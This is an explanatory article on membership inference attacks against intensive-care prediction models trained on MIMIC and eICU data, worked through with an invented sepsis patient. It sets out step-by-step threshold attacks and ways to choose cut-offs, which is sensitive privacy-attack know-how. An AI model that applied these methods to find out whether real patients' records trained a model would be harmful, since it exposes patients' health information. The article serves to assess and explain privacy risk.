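# Membership inference against clinical prediction models trained on intensive-care records

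## What is an intensive-care prediction model, and what is membership inference?

An intensive-care prediction model is a computer program that uses the measurements in a critically ill patient's record to estimate outcomes such as whether the patient will leave hospital alive or what their blood pressure will be tomorrow. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit the records of thousands of earlier patients. The finished model often makes slightly smaller errors on those records than on others, and an outsider can try to use the difference to work out which patients' records were used in training. Security researchers call this a membership inference attack. A record or patient in the training data is called a member, any other is a non-member, and the model under attack is the target model.

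### The record of an intensive-care stay

Nurses in intensive care chart heart rate, blood pressure and breathing about once an hour. Laboratory results arrive only when a doctor has ordered the test, which may be every few hours for one substance and never for another. Staff also record drug infusions, whose doses they raise and lower through the day. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission, although the median stay in intensive care lasted only 2.1 days.

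Take an invented patient, Helen Marsh, who is 58 and under treatment for lymphoma. She arrives in intensive care with pneumonia and sepsis, a response to infection so violent that it damages the body's own organs. Her first five hours might look like this:

| Hour | Heart rate (per min) | Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | Oxygen saturation (%) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) | Bilirubin (mg/dL) |
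|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 58 | 91 | 4.2 | 1.9 | | |
| 2 | 121 | 55 | 93 | | | 0.10 | |
| 3 | 115 | 62 | 94 | | | 0.14 | |
| 4 | 112 | 66 | 95 | 3.1 | | 0.14 | |
| 5 | 109 | 67 | 95 | | | 0.12 | |

Thirteen of the 35 cells are empty, even though these columns are more complete than most. Fracarolli, Staniek and Riezler (2025), in *Embedding-Space Data Augmentation to Prevent Membership Inference Attacks in Clinical Time Series*, laid out real stays on the same kind of hourly grid with 131 columns, and 89% of the cells were empty. Only six variables, among them heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, were reasonably complete. Forty-two columns had no value for more than 99% of the hours. They used a common remedy, filling each gap with the variable's average and giving the model a second grid, called a mask, that marks which cells hold real measurements.

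### MIMIC and eICU

Most research on these attacks in intensive care uses two groups of public US datasets. MIMIC comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and two versions are still in use, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The eICU database comes from a telehealth service run by Philips, whose remote staff help monitor patients in many hospitals.

| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | eICU |
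|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 (Boston) | 1 (the same) | 208 across the US |
| Years of admission | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 | 2014–2015 |
| Patients with a unit stay | 38,597 adults | 65,366 | 139,367 |
| Unit stays | 53,423 | 94,458 | 200,859 |

MIMIC-IV also covers the emergency department, which brings its total to 364,627 people (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). The Boston hospital does not take part in the Philips service, so eICU is independent of MIMIC (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database*). MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, however, overlap from 2008 to 2012, and nobody can match patients across the two by number because the team assigned new patient numbers for MIMIC-IV. A researcher who treated all MIMIC-IV patients as non-members of a model trained on MIMIC-III would therefore misclassify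 some. To avoid this, researchers can use a subset of MIMIC-III that contains only patients absent from MIMIC-IV (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*).

All three databases are de-identified under the US health privacy law HIPAA, whose "safe harbor" rule lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including names, addresses and exact dates. The MIMIC team shifted each patient's dates by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200. The offset is the same throughout a patient's record, so blood tests taken four hours apart remain four hours apart. The databases do not give exact ages for patients over 89. The measurements stay close to what the staff charted because researchers need accurate values, and membership inference attacks use these measurements.

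Downloads go through PhysioNet, a data repository that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to found. Applicants must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. The MIMIC agreement forbids users from trying to identify patients or sharing the data with third parties, which PhysioNet's *2025 News* (2025) says includes sending records to online language models through a programming interface. The *eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) also requires training and a signature. Since July 2025, PhysioNet has blocked users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from certain controlled datasets under a Justice Department rule. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) explains the rule but does not name the datasets. In June 2026, PhysioNet (2026) warned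 applicants of significant delays in approval.

In its guidelines, the MIMIC team asks researchers to treat any model derived from the data as sensitive and to share it only under the same agreement that covers the records.

### What the models predict

The classic prediction target is death in hospital. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019) made it a standard test on MIMIC-III, using 17 variables from 42,276 stays. The task is to estimate, from the first 48 hours in intensive care, the probability that the patient will die before discharge. A related task is to estimate, at every hour of the stay, the probability of death in the next 24 hours. That task was meant to predict any rapid decline, but it uses death because death was the closest event that MIMIC-III labels precisely. The benchmark also includes predicting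 the remaining length of stay.

Sepsis appears in their benchmark only as a diagnosis. The model uses data from the whole stay to identify which of 25 conditions were present, including septicemia, which occurred in about 14% of stays. A warning would be more useful to a hospital, so other models estimate each hour whether sepsis is about to begin. The 2019 PhysioNet challenge was a contest to build models of this kind.

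Forecasting models produce much more output. Fracarolli and colleagues' model takes 24 hours of a patient's record and predicts every variable over the next 24. To get more training examples from each patient, they cut every stay into overlapping windows. The first window uses hours 0 to 24 to predict hours 24 to 48, and each later window starts four hours after the one before, through the early days of the stay. This raised the number of MIMIC-III examples from 21,573 to 342,213 and the number of eICU examples from 65,053 to 868,487.

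Suppose Helen Marsh's stay lasted 72 hours. With 48-hour windows starting every four hours, each split equally between input and forecast, her stay holds seven windows. Eight months later she returns for a 60-hour stay, which holds four more. Neighbouring windows share 20 of their 24 input hours. If some of her eleven windows went into the training data and others into the test data, it would be unclear whether to count her as a member. Fracarolli and colleagues avoid this by dividing the data by patient, so that all eleven windows go into the same set.

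### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a model owner and a guesser:

1. The owner gathers the records of, say, 2,000 patients and tosses a coin for each one.
2. The owner trains the target model on the patients who came up heads and sets the rest aside.
3. The owner hands the guesser one record, perhaps Helen Marsh's, together with scoring access: the guesser may submit the record and receive the model's prediction or error, but has no view of the model's internal numbers.
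4. The guesser answers "member" or "non-member", and the two play again with another record.

Blind guessing is right half the time. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contest using two models that are identical except that one had the target record in its training data. The guesser wins by reliably telling which model produced the output. The guesser learns only whether the record was in the training data, and the value of knowing this depends on what the training patients have in common, such as a diagnosis.

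A game over windows can also show whether a person is in the training data. If the guesser correctly labels one of Helen Marsh's eleven windows as a member, she is in the training data, whatever the guesses about the other ten. Knolle and colleagues therefore give each patient the score of that patient's most exposed record.

### Keeping score

The guesser's raw material is usually the loss, a number for how wrong the model is on one record. For forecasts it is the mean squared error over the cells that hold a real measurement:

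loss = (1/n) × Σ (predicted value − measured value)²

Here n is the number of measured cells, and each variable is expressed in standard deviations so that all share a common scale. If Helen Marsh's forecast hours held three measurements, and the model missed them by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss would be (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.81) / 3, or about 0.37. For a model that outputs a probability, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If a patient survives, the loss is 0.11 when the model had forecast a 90% chance of survival and 0.51 when it had forecast 60%.

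The simplest guesser picks a cut-off and answers "member" whenever the loss falls below it. Two rates then describe the result. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the guesser labels as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that get the same label. Invented counts for 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members show how both move with the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Members labelled "member" | Non-members labelled "member" | TPR | FPR | TPR/FPR ratio |
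|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Middle | 300 | 100 | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Loose | 700 | 500 | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |

The TPR/FPR ratio is how many times more likely a member is than a non-member to be labelled "member". At a ratio of 1, the label gives no information about membership. The ratio's meaning does not depend on the coin toss in the game, because it multiplies whatever odds the guesser started with. If one in ten people on the guesser's list is a member, the starting odds are 1 to 9. A "member" label at the middle cut-off raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of one in four. At the strict cut-off, the odds become 20 to 9 and the probability about 69%, but the guesser identifies only 2% of the members. Ratios at strict cut-offs are also unreliable in small tests. The 20 in the table is based on one mislabelled non-member, and a second would halve it.

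The attack AUC does not depend on a choice of cut-off. It is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as the cut-off moves from the strictest to the loosest, and it equals the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.64, which is middling even though the attack's strictest labels are right far more often than chance. For this reason, Fracarolli and colleagues, following Nicholas Carlini and others, look separately at very low FPRs.

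An AUC can also be calculated for a single record. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random subsets of patients and, for each record, compared the models trained with it and those trained without it. A record-level AUC near 1 means that an attacker can almost always tell whether that record was in the training data, even if most other records are safe.

### Re-identification and reconstruction

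Re-identification is a different privacy attack, which starts with an unnamed record and finds out whose it is. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from Washington State, where researchers compared a hospital database without names against news stories containing the word "hospitalized". Using postcodes, diagnoses and admission dates, they matched 35 of the 81 stories to exactly one record each. The date shifts in MIMIC make such matching harder, but they do little against membership inference, where the attacker already has the record and knows whose it is.

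In reconstruction, by contrast, the attacker lacks the record and tries to recover its contents from the model. An attacker who extracted Helen Marsh's lactate values from a forecasting model without already having them would have reconstructed part of her record. Zhumagambetov and colleagues mention an audit of synthetic financial data that found real names, phone numbers and email addresses copied verbatim from the training text. Successful membership inference does not imply that reconstruction is possible, since an attacker can guess membership correctly every time without learning any measurement they didn't already have.

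### Origins of the attack

Membership inference was used on published statistics before it was used on trained models. In 2008 the geneticist Nils Homer and colleagues showed that the averages published by a genetic study could reveal whether a particular person had taken part. Genetic studies of a disease used to post how common a variant was among the patients at each of many positions in the genome. Homer's test checked whether a person's DNA at each position was closer to the study's average or to that of the general population. If the person's value is 0.5, the population average 0.30 and the study average 0.31, the difference in distance is 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01 in favour of membership. A single position is not enough to establish membership, but the small differences add up over many thousands of positions. The US National Institutes of Health responded by moving such averages from open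 web pages to controlled access.

Reza Shokri, Marco Stronati, Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov brought the question to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017). They trained models to imitate the target, compared those models' outputs on records inside and outside their training data, and used the pattern to infer whether a given record had been in the target's training data. Some of the targets were built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of the datasets they tested came from Texas hospital discharges, and the task was to predict which of the hundred most common procedures was the patient's main one. Those records listed diagnoses, procedures and personal details as yes-or-no entries and contained no hourly measurements.

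## How can a model's errors show who was in its training data?

Shokri and colleagues found that their attack was more accurate on models with a larger generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average error on new data and on its training data. A model with a large gap is overfitted, meaning it fits details of its training records that do not recur in other people's. But models of different types leaked different amounts of information even when they had the same gap.

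### Why training favours the training records

Suppose a hospital uses a very simple model that forecasts every patient's lactate as the average of its training patients' values. If four training patients had 1, 2, 2 and 3 mmol/L, the forecast is 2. Helen Marsh, the invented patient with lymphoma and sepsis, has a lactate of 7, so the forecast for her is too low by 5. Adding her to the training data raises the average to 3, which reduces the error for her to 4 but increases it for three of the other four patients.

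Linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of a patient's measurements, follows an exact rule:

error with the record in training = (1 − h) × error without it

The number h, called the leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly a record's own outcome affects the model's prediction for that record. In the five-patient average, h is 1/5, so including a patient's record reduces the error for that patient from 5 to 4. Leverage is high for patients with unusual measurements because few other records are similar enough to have much effect on their predictions.

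Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, used this rule to calculate how much a record's presence in the training data lowers its squared error on average. For bell-shaped data and a large training set, the drop is roughly

2 × e² × d / (n − p)

where n is the number of training records and p the number of measurements the model uses. The distance d says how unusual the patient's measurements are, and e is how far the patient's outcome lies from what even a perfect linear model would predict. The most exposed patients are therefore both unusual and badly predicted.

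With 2,020 records and 20 measurements, an ordinary patient has a d of about 20, and being in the training data lowers that patient's loss by about 2%. For a patient with a d of 200, it lowers the loss by 17%. With ten times as many records, these reductions shrink to about 0.2% and 2%.

Neural networks have no such exact formula. Dorseuil and colleagues applied the same two quantities, leverage and error, to the last layer of several networks and ranked the training records by risk. In two of their tests they trained only the last layer, which fits a theory developed for linear models. On images of blood cells, the top 5% of their ranking contained about 90% of the most exposed 1% of records, compared with 74% for a ranking by loss alone. On short film reviews, it contained under 10%, slightly worse than the ranking by loss.

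In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) tracked an image classifier during training. Its accuracy on the training images increasingly exceeded its accuracy on new ones, and its outputs for the two groups grew more different. A network with about 770,000 parameters had an accuracy gap of 12 percentage points and an attack AUC of 0.60, while a larger one with 11 million had a gap of 16 points and an AUC of 0.64.

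### The threshold attack

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned the gap into an attack that needs one query to the model and one extra number, the average training error, which developers often publish:

1. Submit the record and obtain the model's prediction.
2. Calculate the loss from the prediction and the true outcome.
3. Answer "member" if the loss is below the average training error, and "non-member" otherwise.

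They compared it with the attack of Shokri and colleagues, which requires training hundreds of imitation models, on three standard image collections. Both attacks caught over 99% of members. They differed in precision, the share of "member" labels that are correct. The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, so precision converts directly into a TPR/FPR ratio:

| Images | Threshold attack: precision | TPR/FPR ratio | Shokri and colleagues: precision | TPR/FPR ratio |
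|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.505 | 1.02 | 0.517 | 1.07 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.694 | 2.3 | 0.72–0.74 | 2.6–2.8 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.874 | 6.9 | over 0.99 | over 99 |

The threshold attack, which takes less computation, is nearly as precise as the other attack on the first two collections. On CIFAR-100, about one in eight of its "member" labels is wrong, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the other attack, so the error rates differ widely even though the precisions look fairly close.

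### Running it on one patient

Fracarolli and colleagues used the threshold attack against intensive-care forecasts. Their loss, the masked mean squared error, is the mean squared error over the measured cells only. Without the mask, most of the loss would come from cells filled in with an average, and it would be a poor measure of how well the model had fitted the patient. Dividing by the number of measured cells makes the loss comparable between patients with few measurements and patients with many. The average training error is the unweighted mean of these losses over all training windows, so a window with eight measurements counts as much as one with eight hundred.

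Suppose the attacker has Helen Marsh's record and submits her first 24 hours to the model. This example uses only three forecast hours and four variables to keep the arithmetic short. That gives twelve cells, eight of which hold a measurement. The invented standard deviations are 20 for heart rate, 15 for mean blood pressure, 1.5 for lactate and 1.0 for creatinine.

| Hour | Variable | Measured | Forecast | Miss, in standard deviations | Squared |
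|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Heart rate | 104 | 98 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 25 | Mean blood pressure | 70 | 76 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 26 | Heart rate | 102 | 94 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 26 | Mean blood pressure | 69 | 78 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 26 | Lactate | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 27 | Heart rate | 98 | 92 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 27 | Mean blood pressure | 72 | 81 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 27 | Creatinine | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

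The squares add up to 2.22, and dividing by eight gives a loss of 0.28. If the developers had reported an average training error of 0.40, the attacker would label her a member.

The label could easily be wrong. A patient who recovers smoothly from planned surgery is easy to forecast and might have a loss of 0.15 whether or not the model was trained on that record, so the attack would always label such a patient a member. If Helen's blood pressure collapsed without warning on the third day, the loss for that window might be 1.10 without her in the training data and 0.90 with her in it. A single cut-off for all patients would miss this drop of 0.20. Likelihood-ratio attacks avoid this problem by estimating each record's loss with and without training on it.

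### What the gap guarantees

Yeom and colleagues measure success by the attacker's advantage, which is TPR minus FPR. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Their best-known result covers any loss that can never exceed some bound B:

advantage = generalisation gap / B

The proof concerns a slightly different attacker, who answers "non-member" with probability loss/B, where B is the maximum loss, instead of using a cut-off. For both training data and new data, the average probability of that answer is the average loss divided by B. The attacker's advantage is the average probability for new data minus the average probability for training data.

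Suppose a model that predicts death or survival is wrong for 10% of training patients and 15% of new ones. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the model is right has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 85%. The attacker's advantage is therefore 5 percentage points, the same as the gap between the model's error rates. If a wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, the maximum loss B is 1. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attacker is then right 52.5% of the time, following the formula (gap/B + 1)/2 in *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022).

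The result does not apply directly to intensive-care forecasts, because it requires a bounded loss and squared error has no upper bound. A developer could cap the loss at 25, the value reached by missing every cell by five standard deviations, but a gap of 0.1 would then guarantee an attacker an advantage of only 0.4 percentage points. The theorem also assumes that records are drawn independently from one population, but overlapping windows from the same stay are not independent.

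The formula also doesn't limit what a different attacker can achieve. Khalil and colleagues measured the accuracy gap and the attacker's advantage on shoppers' purchase histories, choosing the best cut-off for each model. Models with gaps of 10.2, 4.3 and 1.6 percentage points gave slightly larger advantages of 13.9, 4.9 and 1.7 points. An image classifier with a gap of 13.5 points gave an advantage of 37 points. They had trained it with label smoothing, which replaces definite labels with slightly less certain ones and apparently left a recognisable pattern in the model's outputs for training images.

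### When errors follow a bell curve

For forecasts of a single number, Yeom and colleagues analysed the cut-off by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of s on training patients and 1.5s on new patients.

The training errors centre on zero, so their average square is s². A loss below that average means an error between −s and +s. On a bell curve, 68.3% of values lie within one standard deviation of the centre, so the attack labels 68.3% of members correctly. New patients' errors have a standard deviation of 1.5s, so the same range extends only 1/1.5, or 0.67, standard deviations either side of zero. It contains 49.5% of their errors, so the FPR is 49.5%.

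An attacker who knew both spreads could choose the cut-off that makes TPR minus FPR as large as possible. Widening the range a little adds some members and some non-members, in proportion to the heights of their two curves at that point. It pays to keep widening until the curves cross, at the error e where

(1/s) × exp(−e² / 2s²) = (1/1.5s) × exp(−e² / 4.5s²)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

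e² = 2s² × ln(1.5) × 2.25/1.25 = 1.46s²

so the best range runs from −1.21s to +1.21s. It contains 77.3% of the training errors. For new patients it reaches 1.21/1.5, or 0.81, standard deviations either side and contains 57.9%.

The best cut-off thus yields an advantage of 19.4 percentage points and the published average 18.8. The TPR/FPR ratio is even slightly higher at the published average, 1.38 against 1.33. The same calculation for other spreads gives:

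| Spread of new errors relative to training errors | Average loss, new relative to training | TPR and FPR at the average training error | Advantage (points) | TPR and FPR at the best cut-off | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 68.3%, 63.7% | 4.6 | 70.5%, 65.9% | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 68.3%, 49.5% | 18.8 | 77.3%, 57.9% | 19.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 68.3%, 38.3% | 30.0 | 82.6%, 50.3% | 32.3 |

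As the two spreads approach each other, the best cut-off approaches s. This is why Yeom and colleagues recommend that an attacker who does not know how much the model overfits use the average training error as the cut-off. A spread on new patients 1.5 times that on training patients is heavy overfitting, since the average loss is then more than twice as high on new patients.

Tests of the theory used linear models and decision trees on three datasets: gene activity in rat eyes, film ratings, and the doses of the blood thinner warfarin prescribed to 4,819 patients. When the attacker knew the spread of the model's errors on both training data and new data, the results agreed with the formula. When the attacker knew only the spread on training data, the attack did much better than predicted, and sometimes better than it did with the cut-off that was best in theory. The training errors had a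 much sharper peak at zero than a bell curve, so a tighter cut-off often worked better.

An intensive-care loss averages many cells, which could help the attacker a great deal because averaging evens out the luck in single cells. If a window held ten measured cells with independent errors, then at the same spread of 1.5, a threshold at the published average would label 56% of members and only 7.5% of non-members as members. These figures are probably much too favourable to the attacker, because errors in real cells are far from independent and the calculation ignores differences in how predictable patients are. For example, a model that fails to predict a patient's collapse will get blood pressure, heart rate and lactate wrong together, for hours.

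### Memorisation behind a small gap

Overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference. Yeom and colleagues proved this with a sabotaged training program. For every real record, the program adds a few artificial ones, scrambling their inputs and labels with secret keys. An attacker who holds the keys scrambles a person's record in the same way, submits it and checks whether the model returns the matching label. On handwritten digits, large enough networks had a generalization gap below 2 percentage points, yet the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9. The sabotage lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

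Few hospitals need to worry about deliberate sabotage, but a model trained normally can also reveal who was in its training data, even when its errors on training records and new records are similar. *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (2022) points out that near-perfect generalisation should make attacks fail only on average. Individual records can still be exposed, and *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) traced such leaks to records with a unique influence on the model. Reducing overfitting can limit how much noise the model learns from a record, but it cannot remove an influence that the model needs for its predictions.

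*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why a model might need to memorise some of its training records. Any large population contains a few common kinds of case and many rare ones. A model often cannot predict a rare kind well until it has been trained on at least one example, and in a training set of n records many kinds appear exactly once. Suppose Helen Marsh is the only training patient whose sepsis followed a particular lymphoma drug. If about one patient in n is like her, another may well arrive, and memorising her outcome will help the model predict theirs. If such patients are far rarer than that, memorising her outcome will not help. One example is not enough to tell which is true, so achieving the lowest error requires memorising the outcomes of both sorts of patient.

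Feldman calculated how much a model's error rate rises when it does not memorise training examples. He assumed 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of case, whose frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples were then the only one of their kind in the training set. A model that did not fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the roughly 15% it could have achieved.

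He also gave memorisation a formal definition. For one record it is

the probability that the model predicts the label correctly when trained with the record − the same probability when trained without it

If models trained with Helen's record predict her outcome correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it only 20%, her memorisation score is the difference, 0.75. The average of these scores over the training data equals the expected gap in accuracy. In a training set of 20,000 patients, a gap of one percentage point could mean that every patient has a score of 0.01, in which case nobody is much exposed. It could also mean that 200 patients have a score of 1 and all the others 0. An attacker who knew how models behave without those 200 records could identify all 200 patients as members. The threshold attack would barely detect them, since a correct prediction for a memorised patient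 looks like a correct prediction for anyone else.

Experiments on images support the theory. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that networks memorise not only mislabelled images and outliers but also unusual images that clearly improve accuracy on similar new ones. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* reported in 2026 that smaller and rarer subgroups leaked more in every dataset it tested.

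Khalil and colleagues offer weaker support than their title suggests. Their best-generalising image model still gave the attacker an advantage of 15 percentage points, and the most exposed images were mainly outliers, such as a cat behind a red net. But that model was right on 99.9% of its training images and 91.8% of new ones. This eight-point gap is ordinary overfitting, and the experiment cannot show how much of the attacker's advantage came from it and how much from memorisation that can occur even when the gap is small.

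It is uncertain how far the argument applies to intensive care. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) doubts that the theoretical settings generalise to more typical datasets. Feldman's proof also covers only labels, such as whether a patient died, and not forecasts of blood pressure or lactate. The closest theory for forecasts is the leverage formula, which is exact only for linear models. It shows that being in the training data improves forecasts most for unusual patients, but not that accurate forecasting requires memorising them.

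## What does an attacker need to have?

The threshold attack on Helen Marsh used her record, the model's error on it and an average training error of 0.40. Researchers have all three because they train the model they attack. Outside an experiment, different people usually hold them. For example, a nurse may have the full record but no way to submit it to the model, and a stranger can download a published model but have no patient records to test.

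### The patient's record

A forecasting model needs 24 hours of Helen's measurements to make its forecast, and the attacker also needs the next 24 hours to measure the error in the predicted blood pressures. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models*, Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues (2024) likewise assume that the attacker has the complete sample and can compare the predicted values with the real ones. They attack models that forecast recordings of the brain (EEG) and heart (ECG). For EEG, the attacker needs little extra data, because the longest forecasts covered 20 readings, or 0.08 seconds at 250 readings a second. An intensive-care attacker needs 48 hours of measurements, which don't exist for a patient who left the unit after 40 hours.

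An attacker needs much less information from the later part of the stay when the model predicts death. For the standard MIMIC-III mortality task, the attacker needs the first 48 hours of measurements and one fact that any relative would know, whether the patient left hospital alive.

The record must also be in the form the model expects. Fracarolli and colleagues keep only the first value of each variable in each hour, which discards 18% of the data points in MIMIC-III. An attacker who kept the last value instead would submit a slightly different record. Their code is public, so anyone can copy the procedure, but a commercial developer might not publish its code.

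Hospital staff are the most likely people to have all this. Patients in the United States can ask for a copy of their records, but a summary of the stay would not be enough. Relatives may have the discharge letter and a few test results. Insurers receive bills that list diagnoses and procedures, but they would need the chart itself to attack a forecasting model. A buyer of stolen data has only what the thieves took, and a billing file contains no hourly blood pressures. An incomplete record can still be useful. Knolle and colleagues found that some emergency patients remained exposed to an attacker who had only basic details such as age, complaints and vital signs. Most of these people already know that Helen was in intensive care, so the attack is useful to them only if membership would tell them something more.

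An attacker who has a patient's chart and access to MIMIC might not need a model trained on it, because they could search the database for her sequence of lactate and creatinine values. The data use agreement forbids this, but it would be simpler than membership inference and probably more reliable. The search would not show whether her record was in the training or the test set, but that distinction matters little to her privacy. Membership inference is therefore a greater concern for models trained on a hospital's private records, which outsiders cannot search.

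### Scoring access

Fracarolli and colleagues assume an interface that lets the attacker submit a record and receive the model's error on it. A research team might offer this so that others can test its model on their own patients. There is little reason for a bedside tool to report its error, because nobody knows the right answer when the tool makes its forecast.

If the interface returns the forecast itself, the attacker has to calculate the error, which requires the real later values and the standard deviation of each variable. An attacker could estimate the standard deviations from public intensive-care data, though this would be somewhat less accurate. If the estimates are all 10% too large, the calculated loss is 17% too low, and Helen's 0.28 becomes 0.23.

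An attacker who sees the full forecast, not just its mean squared error, can compare the shapes of the predicted and real curves, as Koren and colleagues did. They fitted a smooth polynomial to each curve to capture the trend, and used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into regular waves, to capture repeating patterns. Their attack used the coefficients of both curves and the distance between them, because a model may reproduce the trend and repeating patterns of its training series especially well even where its point-by-point errors are unremarkable. Adding these features improved the attack by 3% to 26%, depending on how far ahead the model forecast.

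Many clinical models return a probability, such as a 10% risk of death. The attacker can convert it back to the model's raw score with the formula ln(p / (1 − p)), so hiding the raw score does not help, but rounding the probability sometimes does. Suppose Helen survives, and the model gives her a 90.2% chance of survival if it was trained on her record and 90.0% if it was not. The loss differs by about 2%, similar to the effect that the leverage formula gave for an ordinary patient in a training set of 2,020 records. A screen that shows whole percentages would display 90% in both cases.

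A tool that shows only "low", "medium" or "high" risk hides differences in loss that an attacker could calculate from exact probabilities. If "low" means a risk of death below 20%, predicted survival probabilities of 90% and 84% fall in the same category, although the losses for a patient who survived are 0.11 and 0.17. The attacker can still guess "member" whenever the category agrees with the outcome. With two categories, however, the advantage of this attack is only the difference between the model's accuracy on training records and on other records, perhaps a few percentage points.

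Published weights, the internal numbers of a trained model, give an attacker the most access. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on a private computer, get unrounded outputs and submit as many records as they like without appearing in the owner's logs. A hospital tool can give the least access, even to staff who use it daily. If it reads measurements directly from the charts of current patients, a doctor may be unable to submit Helen's stay from last year.

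### Training error or test error?

The threshold attack uses the average training error, but papers on prediction models more often report the error on test patients, because that shows how well the model works on new patients. The results Fracarolli and colleagues list for their forecasting models are test errors, 0.51 on MIMIC-III and 0.56 on eICU.

The average test error is normally higher than the average training error, so an attacker who uses it as the threshold labels more patients as members. If the training average is 0.40 and the test average is 0.50, a patient outside the training data with a loss of 0.45 becomes a false positive. The bell-curve model from the previous section gives an idea of how much this weakens the attack. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of errors on new patients divided by the standard deviation on training patients, and the errors in different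 cells are independent.

| Measured cells | Spread | TPR and FPR at the training average | Ratio | TPR and FPR at the test average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 68.3%, 63.7% | 1.07 | 72.9%, 68.3% | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 68.3%, 49.5% | 1.38 | 86.6%, 68.3% | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 56.0%, 39.7% | 1.41 | 72.2%, 56.0% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 56.0%, 7.5% | 7.5 | 98.7%, 56.0% | 1.8 |

The choice of average hardly matters with one cell or a small gap, but it has a large effect in the last row. There, using the test average identifies nearly every member but also labels more than half of the non-members as members, and the ratio falls from 7.5 to 1.8.

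If an attacker uses the average error on new patients as the threshold, and at least half of those patients have errors below it, the FPR is at least 50%. The TPR cannot exceed 100%, so the TPR/FPR ratio cannot exceed 2. That condition is likely to hold for forecasts, because a few patients with very large errors pull the average up. On MIMIC-III, Fracarolli and colleagues measured a ratio of 3.5 using the average training error as the threshold. An attacker who had only their published test error would probably have done no better than 2.

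Anyone who can score many records can do without a published average:

1. Collect the records of, say, 1,000 patients who cannot have been in the training data.
2. Submit them all to the model and sort the losses from lowest to highest.
3. Use the tenth-lowest loss as the cut-off.

About 1% of non-members should fall below the cut-off. With only ten patients below it, the true rate could easily lie between 0.5% and 1.7%, but the attacker has chosen the false-positive rate directly and knows roughly how far to trust a "member" label. The method does not estimate the true-positive rate, so the attacker does not know how many members the cut-off will miss.

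To set a loss cut-off that only 1% of non-members fall below, an attacker needs records of patients who were not in the training data. Hospital staff can use records of patients who arrived after the developers finished training. An outsider can use public records from elsewhere, such as eICU for a model trained in Boston, but patients in other hospitals may be harder for the model to predict. If so, their losses would be higher, the attacker would set the cut-off too high, and more than 1% of the Boston non-members would fall below it.

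### What US rules make developers disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the certification rules for hospital record software. Since January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces the regulation that lists them. They include the tool's validity on test data from the same source as the training data and on data from elsewhere, but not its performance on the training data. Developers may mark the result on outside data as unavailable, but not the result on their own test data.

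The regulation also does not specify how to measure validity. A developer could report how well the tool ranks patients by risk, but an attacker cannot calculate an average loss from that. The software must show this information only to "a limited set of identified users", so the rule might let a hospital employee see a test result but would not help an outsider.

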